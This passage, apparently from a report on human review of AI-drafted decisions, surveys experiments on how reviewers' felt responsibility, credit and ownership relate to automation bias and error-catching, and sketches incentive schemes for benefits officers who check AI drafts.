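This experiment looked at selfish choices rather than mistakes, and nobody in it was approving a draft. But if people judge reviewers similarly, they will blame an officer who approves a wrong refusal less than one who overrules a correct grant, even though both wrongly refused a claimant and the second didn't simply accept the system's draft. Officers who noticed this would learn that approving a draft is safer for them than overruling it.

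Leniency toward the decision-makers in Leib and colleagues' study made some sense, because advice can sway people and checking it wasn't these participants' job. But the officer's job is to find wrong drafts, so a draft's recommendation alone doesn't excuse the officer for approving a wrong one.

### Errors to check for

Before settling on a division of credit and blame, an appraiser or investigator can check it for these errors:

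- Giving an officer less credit just because she used AI. Compare her with other officers who had the same drafts, and look at what each of them checked.
- Counting only the writing. Ask who made sure that the decision was correct, as well as who composed it.
- Judging her care by how the case turned out. Show the file to a colleague who doesn't know the result, and ask what a careful reviewer would have opened.
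- Moving the machine's blame onto whoever is left. If the claimant's or the officer's share has grown, name something that person did or failed to do. If there is nothing new to name, put the share back.
- Blaming someone less because the list of parties is long. Judge each person separately before reading the whole list, and don't make the moral blame add up to 100%.
- Treating agreement with the draft as an excuse. Imagine that the officer had made the same mistake by overruling a draft, and see whether the judgement changes.
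- Assuming that a supervisor was in control. Find out how long she had for each file and what happened to the last person who rejected a draft.

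## Whether reviewers feel less responsible when AI writes the draft

The benefits officer may judge her own responsibility differently from how others judge it. How responsible she feels doesn't determine how much credit or blame she deserves, but agencies have a reason to care about it, because a reviewer who thinks the computer is responsible for a decision may not check it properly.

One recent experiment seems to support the expectation that reviewers feel less responsible when AI writes the draft, but another set of experiments seems to show the opposite. The results differ partly because the researchers measured feelings of responsibility differently.

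### How researchers measure the feeling

The simplest method is a rating scale. People read a sentence such as "I was responsible for the crash" and mark how much they agree, from 1 to 7. Each party gets its own scale, so someone can hold both herself and the developer fully responsible. But the scale doesn't show whether by "responsible" she means that she caused the crash, that she was at fault, or only that preventing it was her job.

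Other researchers measure responsibility with a slider that has the participant at one end and her partner at the other. Every point she gives herself reduces her partner's share, so she can't answer that both were fully responsible or that neither was. If her score rises from 40 to 50, she may feel more responsible, or she may just think her partner was less responsible.

Psychologists also study the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people about it or test it indirectly. When people deliberately press a key that causes a sound, they tend to judge the time between the press and the sound as shorter than it was. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) explain that this effect, called *intentional binding*, reverses when the action is involuntary.

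Intentional binding is hard to fake because few people know what their estimates of millisecond intervals reveal. But it measures the sense of control over events within about a second of each other, and someone can feel in full control of a keyboard without feeling responsible for a refused claim. It may also work less well when people work with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that it tracked people's sense of agency when they worked with another person but not when they worked with a computer.

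### Overseers with one option

The experiment in *Don't blame me* varied how many actions people could choose from. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action like landing or flying higher. The screen always listed six actions, but depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one.

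In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have a crash to judge. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

People with one option felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had done less to cause it, than people in any other group. The researchers found no difference between two, four and six options, so two were apparently enough for people to keep feeling responsible. The effect was large. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that the number of options explained about 36% of the variation in people's rankings on this question.

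The people with one option also chose faster and saved more drones. They were more accurate by design, because the only action they could select was the right one. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that narrowing a reviewer's choices would help if the AI were sometimes wrong.

According to the paper's abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer didn't change between the groups. The results section reports the same for the developer, but it also reports that people with one option and people with six differed significantly in how responsible they rated the system. This effect was much smaller, at about 4% of the variation by the same calculation, and the wording doesn't make clear which group rated the system as more responsible. So we can't tell whether people held the system more responsible when they felt less responsible themselves.

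The people with several options felt responsible for a crash that none of them could have prevented. They probably assumed that another button would have worked. The group with one option judged their control more accurately. The officer who refused the warehouse worker is more like the people with several options. She could have rejected the draft, so the decision felt like hers, but nothing in the file would have led her to the right answer.

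Participants in the experiment could also decline all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Declining couldn't save the drone, so it wasn't much of a choice. A reject button may offer just as little choice if the software sends every rejected draft back to the officer's queue. If she can reject a draft and decide the claim herself, she has at least two real options, and on this evidence she should keep most of her feeling of responsibility.

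*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other results from the same experiment. People with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, although they enjoyed it about as much. The gap in autonomy grew with practice. After the first flight, people with six options felt about half a point more autonomous on a seven-point scale than people with one option, a difference that could be chance. After the fifth flight, the difference was about a full point.

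The researchers asked about responsibility only once, after the last flight, so we don't know whether that feeling also fades with practice. Ten flights take less than an hour, while a benefits officer may review drafts for years. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. Some of them began to manipulate the data to regain some influence. They evidently still cared about the decisions, but an agency would not want its reviewers to manipulate data.

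### An AI or a colleague as partner

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite result. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a team of two that processed bank loans. The team's other member was either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without saying which member had made it. In three of the studies, some or all of the participants imagined being on the team themselves and used sliders to say how responsible they were:

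| Study | Own responsibility beside an AI (0–100) | Own responsibility beside a colleague (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| Study 3 | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| Study 4 | 55.64 | 45.30 |

People took more responsibility when their partner was a machine. This is surprising because people usually like to shift blame away from themselves, and here they could have blamed an unpopular machine.

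Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague, so they treat the person working with it as the one who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants judged another employee and saw that employee as more autonomous when working with an AI than with a human colleague. This difference accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. Later studies did not support two other explanations, that people take more responsibility because the AI threatens their self-worth or because they think it has less of a mind. But the researchers measured autonomy only when participants judged someone else, so it is an assumption that people reason about themselves in the same way.

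The participants only imagined reading a loan application, making a mistake and harming an applicant. A real employee with a job to lose might be less generous. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, so they were freer to choose an analysis after seeing the data.

The comparison is a bigger problem for applying the result to drafts, because nobody in these studies imagined working alone. In Study 1, people paired with an AI still took slightly less than half of the responsibility. A loan officer deciding alone would presumably give herself a score near 100. People could therefore feel more responsible when working with an AI than with a colleague, but still much less responsible than when working alone.

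Answers also varied widely around the averages. In Study 1, the standard deviation, which measures this spread, was 33 points when responsibility was shared with an AI and 24 when it was shared with a colleague. Some people must have taken most of the responsibility while others gave most of it to the AI. Even if the average looked reassuring, an agency would have more reason to worry about the second group.

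### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues studied what people feel when a computer acts for them. In their second experiment, 47 people played a game in which a cartoon ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, a synthetic voice announced the direction and the ghost moved.

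Allowing for the actual lengths of the gaps, players judged the gap between their keypress and the voice as shorter than the gap between the voice and the movement. By this indirect measure, they felt in control of the computer's reply but not of where the ghost went, and choosing the direction made no detectable difference. It made a large difference when the researchers asked players outright whether they had caused the movement. Players mostly said they had if they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it if they had pressed the space bar, even when they won points.

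An officer who signs whatever arrives is like a player pressing the space bar, while one who reads the file and decides whether to grant or refuse is more like a player picking an arrow. But unlike the players, whose instructions the computer carried out, an officer approves something the computer has proposed, and this may weaken her sense of agency further. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact but a lot of help reduced it, even when that help brought them closer to their goals.

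The direct and indirect measures can even move in opposite directions. According to the preprint of *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack despite a risk of collateral damage. The indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, but the cadets said they felt less responsible when they interacted with either of two AIs.

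Asking a reviewer directly seems the better way to learn how responsible she feels. Felt responsibility concerns what she thinks she must answer for, and no test based on milliseconds could detect that she feels responsible for a letter that reaches a claimant three days after she signs it.

### Text that people sign but don't feel is theirs

A reviewer also puts her name to words she didn't write. Psychologists use the term *psychological ownership* for the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. A manager can feel responsible for a memo without feeling that it is hers, but the two feelings are close enough that some questionnaires combine them.

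In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested this in two early experiments with GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. In the first, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and uploaded them to a website. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI text for the second, picked one of three AI texts for the third, and were given an AI text for the fourth.

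People felt much less ownership of the AI's texts than of the one they had written themselves. Whether they had edited the AI's text, chosen it or just received it made no detectable difference to this feeling, though 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Editing did make people feel more in control than choosing or receiving did. An officer who corrects a few sentences of a draft might feel in control of it without feeling that it is her own work.

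Most participants still put only their own names on the AI's postcards. Six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field, depending on how they had produced the text. The paper is named after this gap between what people felt and what they declared. Part of the gap came from how the form asked for authors. In the second experiment, 96 people picked authors from a list that included the AI, and 74% named it.

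That experiment also compared the AI with a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha, using the same AI-written postcards. People felt slightly more ownership when they believed the AI had written the text than when they believed Sasha had, and they credited Sasha more often (82%) than the AI. This fits well with Nyilasy and colleagues' result. People keep more ownership of the text and more responsibility when they work with a machine than when they work with another person.

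Later studies suggest that people's sense of ownership depends on how the AI helps. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews findings that people feel less ownership when the AI acts as the writer than when it acts as an editor, and more when they work its suggestions into the text by hand than when software inserts them. With an approve button, the AI writes the text and software inserts it, which are the two conditions linked to less ownership. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reports that academic writers mostly value ownership of their ideas and content, while creative writers value ownership of the form and wording. Officials are probably more like the academics, and an AI draft gives them the conclusion as well as the wording.

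People can feel less ownership of a text even when they write most of it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a project proposal and a cover letter with an AI that offered one sentence at a time, only on request. The order of the tasks varied. About 30% of the text in the assisted tasks came from the AI. On a seven-point ownership scale that included a question about responsibility, participants rated the proposal about one point lower than the email, and the cover letter 0.85 points lower. The email was also a different kind of writing, so some of the drop may have come from the task rather than the AI.

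Half the participants received AI suggestions styled after a sample of their own writing. They used more of the AI's text than the other participants did, but felt about 0.4 points more ownership. An agency could presumably get a similar effect by training its system to write like each officer. The officers would feel more attached to their drafts without having read any more of the files, so a rise in ownership would not be good evidence of better reviewing.

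### How the results fit together

In both the drone and loan studies, people connected responsibility with being free to choose, so the studies disagree less than they seem to. The drone overseer with only one option felt less responsible. In the loan studies, the human seemed freer than the AI, so people expected the human to answer for the mistake. A reviewer who can really reject a draft should therefore feel more responsible than one who can't, even if both use the same system.

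The studies also differ in what they compare AI with. The drone experiment compared people who all worked with an AI, Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a colleague, and the postcard and office-writing experiments compared AI help with no help. Together, the results suggest that people feel most attached to what they do alone, less to what they do with an AI, and least to what they do with another person. This order is a guess, because no study here tested all three for felt responsibility. Research on observers doesn't quite fit it. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) found that an AI's input lowered a decision-maker's perceived responsibility about as much as a human adviser's did.

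If that guess is right, the effect depends on what the AI replaced. Agency officers who used to write every decision alone would feel less responsible when AI writes the drafts. A judge who used to sign a clerk's drafts and now signs an AI's might feel more responsible.

The researchers also asked their questions at different times. Participants in the drone and loan studies answered when they already had a crash or a discrimination complaint to explain. People may feel differently before any harm occurs. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments in which more than 8,000 participants acted less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who let an AI take part in dividing money gave less to the recipient, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it.

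The people in these experiments chose to delegate, and many of them gained from it, whereas the benefits officer did neither. The experiments also mainly recorded behavior, so a weaker sense of responsibility is only one possible explanation for the results. But they make it plausible that someone could feel little responsibility when handing a choice to a machine and a lot when the choice turns out badly.

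An officer might approve a draft decision against the warehouse worker without hesitation, then feel terrible when he wins his appeal nine weeks later. Only what she feels while reviewing the draft can affect how carefully she checks it. Most evidence on felt responsibility concerns what people feel afterwards, so it could make reviewers seem more conscientious than they are when they sign.

### Lost credit or lost control

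Getting less credit for a decision might make reviewers feel less responsible for it. None of the experiments described here tests this. The drone experiment varied how much control people had, but not the groups' pay or the praise for saving a drone. The loan studies varied the partner and covered only failures, so there was no credit to lose.

The writing experiments changed people's control over a text and their claim to credit for it at the same time. Someone who writes her own postcard has more of both, so either could explain why it feels more like hers. In Draxler and colleagues' first experiment, people who felt more in control of a text also felt more ownership of it, but the connection was weak. Credit may therefore also contribute to the feeling of ownership, but effort, style or pride could equally do so.

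Feelings of authorship and responsibility may rise and fall together. In the earlier finding by He and colleagues, employees kept more of the authorship when an AI had helped them than when a colleague had, and people seem to keep more responsibility when they work with an AI too. But the evidence comes from different people doing different tasks, so it can't show that one feeling causes the other.

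An agency could separate the effects of control and credit by giving four groups of reviewers the same drafts, with the same errors, pay and penalties. Two groups could reject and rewrite drafts, while the other two could only approve them or pass them to a supervisor. Within each pair, the agency would credit one group for its correct decisions and credit the system for the other group's. It would ask all reviewers, just before they signed and again after they learned the result, how responsible they felt.

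The benefits officer belongs in the group that can reject drafts but gets little credit. If that group felt less responsible than reviewers with the same powers and full credit, the loss of credit would be part of the reason. If only the reviewers who couldn't reject drafts felt less responsible, praising them more would probably not help, and the agency would have to give them back some control.

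## Whether less credit or felt responsibility leads to less careful checking

An agency that gives its officers little credit may be treating them unfairly, but claimants suffer only if the officers then miss more wrong drafts. People who worry about this are relying on a chain of claims:

1. Reviewers get less credit for a correct decision when an AI system wrote the draft.
2. Getting less credit makes them feel less responsible for the decision, or less motivated to work on it.
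3. Reviewers who feel less responsible or less motivated check less carefully.
4. Reviewers who check less carefully miss more errors.

The experiments on pay and praise support the first claim fairly well, though mostly for other kinds of work. Faas, Nyilasy and their colleagues measured how responsible people felt but not how carefully they checked, so their experiments can't show whether the feeling affects claimants. The last claim doesn't always hold, because an officer may study a file for half an hour and still miss a mistake if she doesn't know the rule it breaks.

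Even if every claim is true, losing credit could have very little effect on missed errors. Suppose a drop of one standard deviation in credit lowers felt responsibility by 0.3 standard deviations, and each of the two later steps shrinks the effect by the same factor. Missed errors would then rise by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which is too little for any agency to notice. Separate evidence for each claim is therefore a poor substitute for a study that changes how much credit reviewers get and counts the errors they miss.

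### Slogans and personal goals

Two recent experiments tested whether people put in less effort when an AI gets the credit for some work or does the writing for them. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help choose a slogan for a campaign about drinking enough water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but some participants believed a human professional had written them and others believed an AI had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own.

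About a quarter of participants suggested an alternative slogan. The AI label reduced the chance of suggesting one by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%, and this effect came mainly from the Dutch sample. Participants made fewer suggestions even though they rated the slogans as worse when they thought an AI had written them.

Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) that found the opposite effect, with an AI label increasing people's effort on a follow-up task. Effort in that experiment meant continuing a reading task, whereas offering a slogan was voluntary and creative, so both results could be right. Reviewing drafts is probably more like the reading task, because the officer has to read what the agency gives her and isn't asked for ideas.

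Neither result is about oversight, because no slogan was right or wrong and participants therefore had no errors to miss. They also had no credit to lose, since they were judging other people's slogans.

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a study of personal goals. Its 470 participants first reflected on the past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while others received three goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure, but two weeks later, 46.6% of the people who had received them had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own.

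People felt much less ownership of the goals the model had written. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, this loss of ownership accounted for all of the drop in motivation and part of the drop in action. That estimate is less certain than the difference in action itself, because the researchers could randomly assign who wrote the goals but not how people felt about them.

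Even if people neglect goals that don't feel like their own, the benefits officer may not neglect work that doesn't feel like hers. A goal of running three times a week achieves nothing unless the person goes running, whereas a claimant is paid once the officer approves the benefit, however the officer feels about the decision. Chi and colleagues draw a similar contrast between goals and AI-written emails and essays, which have usually served their purpose once sent.

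Low ownership might even help a reviewer. Chi and colleagues mention the "IKEA effect", in which people value a product more because they assembled it themselves, whatever its quality. Similarly, an officer may find it easier to throw out a draft she has no attachment to than to admit that a decision she wrote is wrong. In the goals experiment, people with little attachment to the AI's text failed to act on it, which would be the right response to a wrong draft.

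### Missing what the machine misses

Long before AI could draft decisions, psychologists were studying careless checking of machines, mostly in simulated cockpits. They divide the effects of automation bias into *omission errors*, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it, and *commission errors*, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. An officer makes an omission error if she overlooks a letter that the draft doesn't mention, and a commission error if she approves a refusal that the file contradicts.

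*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

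The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, and students with one missed 2.44. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. With a similar aid, a benefits agency could make more correct decisions in total while its officers overlook mistakes they would have caught alone.

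In the same experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This fits the chain, but only 39 people answered, and they answered after the task. A student who had relied heavily on the aid might say afterwards that it had taken over the responsibility, even if she hadn't felt that way while working.

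In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and may have been busy. An agency that requires a second signature may therefore gain less than it hopes. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each message helped. Explaining the two kinds of error did reduce one of them. Students given that explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training.

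### Telling people that they are responsible

If carelessness comes from feeling less responsible, making people responsible should reduce it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another flight simulation in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants checked the automated system more and made better decisions when the researchers made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

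But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis suggested that the pilots' own sense of being accountable mattered instead. However, a pilot who is careful by temperament may both feel accountable and check more. If so, getting a careless pilot to feel accountable might not make him check more.

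Kupfer and colleagues then tested a reminder of responsibility on people using an AI system that rated job applicants. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

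One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The table shows how responsible each group felt and what it did for the first job.

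| Group | Felt responsibility (1–5) | Detailed pages opened | Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

The reminder made people feel more responsible, but it didn't reliably lead them to open more pages than the group with basic instructions. The warning about errors did get people to open more pages. Neither message reliably improved their choices, although across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49 for the first job).

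This is fairly weak evidence against a link between felt responsibility and care. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The question about responsibility was also odd, because it asked whether participants had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law, and only the third group had just read about that law. Kupfer and colleagues add that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so the other groups may have felt responsible too.

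### A bonus for accuracy

The closest thing to a test of the whole chain is an experiment with money. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten figures and accepted each one or marked it as incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

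Beck and colleagues paid every participant £1.95 and told half of them that the most accurate 10% would receive another 75p. The offer made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught. Participants may already have been doing their best, as the researchers suggest, or the bonus may have been too small. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, it was worth an average of 7.5p, or about 4% of the basic pay.

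Other rewards have worked better. Li and Fan's *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making* reports two experiments in which rewarding people for finding and correcting biased predictions reduced the bias in the results. So the failure of one small bonus doesn't show that reviewers are indifferent to rewards.

A bonus also differs from credit. The benefits officer might care more about her manager knowing she caught the mistake in the school cleaner's claim than about winning 75p. Beck and colleagues offered some people extra money but took no recognition away from anyone. Losing credit that one used to have may feel worse than never receiving a bonus.

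### A harsh mark from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied professionals doing a familiar task. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI, then asked each teacher to give their own.

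When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

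If benefits officers behaved like these teachers, they would be more likely to leave a wrongful refusal uncorrected when an AI had written it than when a colleague had, but about equally likely to leave a wrongful grant uncorrected in either case. However, Goulas and colleagues measured how far each mark was from the fair one, not how many teachers caught the error. Every teacher also saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one.

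The result is clearer than its explanation. Teachers also rated whoever had proposed the mark on qualities including ability and responsibility. In separate analyses, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility. A teacher who thinks the AI is answerable for a mark may feel that the mark isn't hers to change, which would fit the idea that people check less carefully when they feel less responsible.

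But the researchers asked about the grader's responsibility, not the teacher's own, and only after the teachers had given their marks. The researchers also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when its mark was harsh. It therefore seems unlikely that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought more highly of it.

### Peer reviewers with and without AI

Most of these experiments used invented tasks, but the ICML peer-review trial took place at a real conference. Kim and colleagues started with 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the looser policy on language models, and randomly moved 10% of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the looser policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and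 the senior researchers who supervised the process rated them very slightly higher.

Allowing some use of AI didn't make peer reviewers noticeably kinder or harsher. It could still have made them less accurate, because a careless reviewer who overrates one paper and underrates another doesn't change the average score. To measure missed errors, the organisers would have had to plant known mistakes in the papers and count how many each group found.

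The trial also didn't test the approval of complete drafts, which even the looser policy prohibited. Even so, 16.2% of survey respondents under that policy said they had used a model to draft an outline or parts of a review, but the survey was anonymous, so Kim and colleagues couldn't compare their reviews with anyone else's. The trial didn't vary responsibility either.

The survey has some evidence about how people felt. Among the peer reviewers who had used a language model, 76.3% said it saved them time and 66.6% said it reduced their effort. Yet 68.6% said their sense of ownership hadn't changed, 20.3% said it had grown, and only 11.1% said it had shrunk. 83.7% said they read and verified the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

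People who use AI for limited help may therefore work less without feeling that the result is less theirs. But these answers probably make the reviewers look better than they were. Fewer than one in ten eligible people took the survey, and 41% of the peer reviewers who reported their award status had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all peer reviewers. The organisers also excluded people they had caught breaking the rules. A few respondents admitted to problems, including one who said a model may sometimes have influenced their final judgement.

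### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that varies how much credit reviewers receive and then counts the errors they catch. The table shows how close recent studies come to doing this.

| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolova and colleagues | Whether an AI or a person got the credit for slogans | Whether people offered a slogan |
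| Chi and colleagues | Who wrote people's goals | Ownership, motivation and action |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Instructions about errors or responsibility | Pages opened and applicants chosen |
| Beck and colleagues | Chance of a bonus, among other things | Errors caught |
| Goulas and colleagues | Whether an AI or a colleague proposed a mark | Distance from the fair mark |
| Kim and colleagues | Rules on using language models | Scores, decisions and length of reviews |

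Such an experiment would be feasible in a large agency. Suppose that losing credit lowers the share of wrong drafts that officers catch from 60% to 54%. An officer who receives 50 wrong drafts a month would then miss three more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 wrong drafts in each group, if we treat every draft as a separate test. Twenty-two officers in each group would receive that many in a month. The experiment would actually need somewhat more officers, because they differ in ability.

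An effect of credit on checking would be harder to detect when errors are rarer. If the agency had the better system, which gets only one draft in 1,000 wrong, the researchers would need about 1,100 officers in each group or would have to plant errors.

### Other reasons why reviewers miss errors

An officer may miss a wrong draft even if she feels fully responsible and gets plenty of credit. The simplest alternative explanation is workload. The benefits officer has time to check only 600 of her 1,000 drafts properly, however responsible she feels for the rest. Peer reviewers told Kim and colleagues that excessive workload was one reason they used language models in ways they thought might be inappropriate. One wrote of being "overwhelmed by review load".

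Errors may also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. Kupfer and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system has worked without mistakes for a long time. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all right or all wrong to create an early impression, and this had no effect on later checking. But three correct figures are a much shorter record than a month of correct drafts. More than half of the figures Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, compared with one in 20 of the benefits officer's drafts, so people in her position would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the study's participants did.

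Trust in the system can also reduce checking. About a week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. An officer who trusts the system may feel as responsible as a sceptical one. She may care a great deal about the claimant and sincerely believe that the draft is correct, as it will be 95% of the time.

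Some reviewers check and still miss the problem because they don't know what to look for, and more credit wouldn't teach them. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

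The software can also discourage corrections. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The benefits officer faces a much bigger difference in effort between approving a draft and rejecting it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that cockpit display design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

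An agency can tell some of these causes apart by looking at its logs. If officers open more files and catch more errors in quiet weeks, workload is probably part of the problem. If they open the right page and still approve a wrong draft, they may need training in the rules. If they leave files unopened even when they have time to read them, the cause is harder to identify, because they might trust the system or feel that the decisions aren't theirs. To test which, the agency could tell some officers how often the drafts are wrong, remind others that they are responsible for the decisions, and see which group opens more files.

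## Rewarding and holding reviewers to account so that they keep checking

If the logs show that officers leave files unopened even when they have time to read them, the agency has to change what it rewards them for or holds them accountable for. The most obvious remedy is to pay officers for each error they catch, and a short calculation shows what that would cost.

### Rewarding catches or checks

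Suppose a careful check costs the benefits officer 2 units of effort and catches 60% of errors. If 5% of drafts are wrong, each check has a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of catching something. A reward of 67 per catch is then worth about 2 units per check on average, which just covers her effort. In general:

smallest reward per catch = cost of a check / (share of drafts that are wrong × share of errors a check catches)

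This reward has to be bigger when the system is better. If only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the reward rises to 667. The agency could lower it by planting known errors among the drafts. About 20 planted drafts for every 1,000 real ones would raise the error rate to 2.5% and lower the reward to 133. The last column of the table assumes that a check takes 15 minutes, so 2 units of effort are worth 15 minutes' pay.

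| Drafts that are wrong | Errors caught in 1,000 checks | Smallest reward per catch | The reward as paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 67 | 8 hours |
| 0.5% | 3 | 667 | 83 hours |
| 2.5%, mostly planted | 15 | 133 | 17 hours |

The agency pays out about 2,000 units in bonuses per 1,000 checks in every row, so planting errors doesn't save it any bonus money. But planting errors makes the officer's income depend less on luck. With the better system and no planted errors, an officer who properly checked 1,000 drafts would have a 20% chance of catching at most one error.

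The calculation assumes that she checks only for the money. An officer who cares about the claimants, or who thinks her salary already covers checking, needs a much smaller reward or none. But few agencies would pay anyone two weeks' wages for catching one error, so such bonuses become less practical as systems improve.

At an error rate of 0.5%, it takes 333 checks to catch one error, so the agency should also ask which drafts are worth checking. It might check every refusal, because a refusal can leave somebody without an income, but only a sample of the grants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants began by regrading everything. Some later proposed concentrating on cases where a mistake was likely or would do the most harm, such as a student who failed because the AI had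 given too few points.

Recent experiments with bonuses have had mixed results. *When Thinking Pays Off* derives a rule much like the one above, in which the bonus equals the cost of the effort divided by the chance of success. It then reports an experiment in which 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept an AI's suggested answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had worked it out themselves when the AI was unsure.

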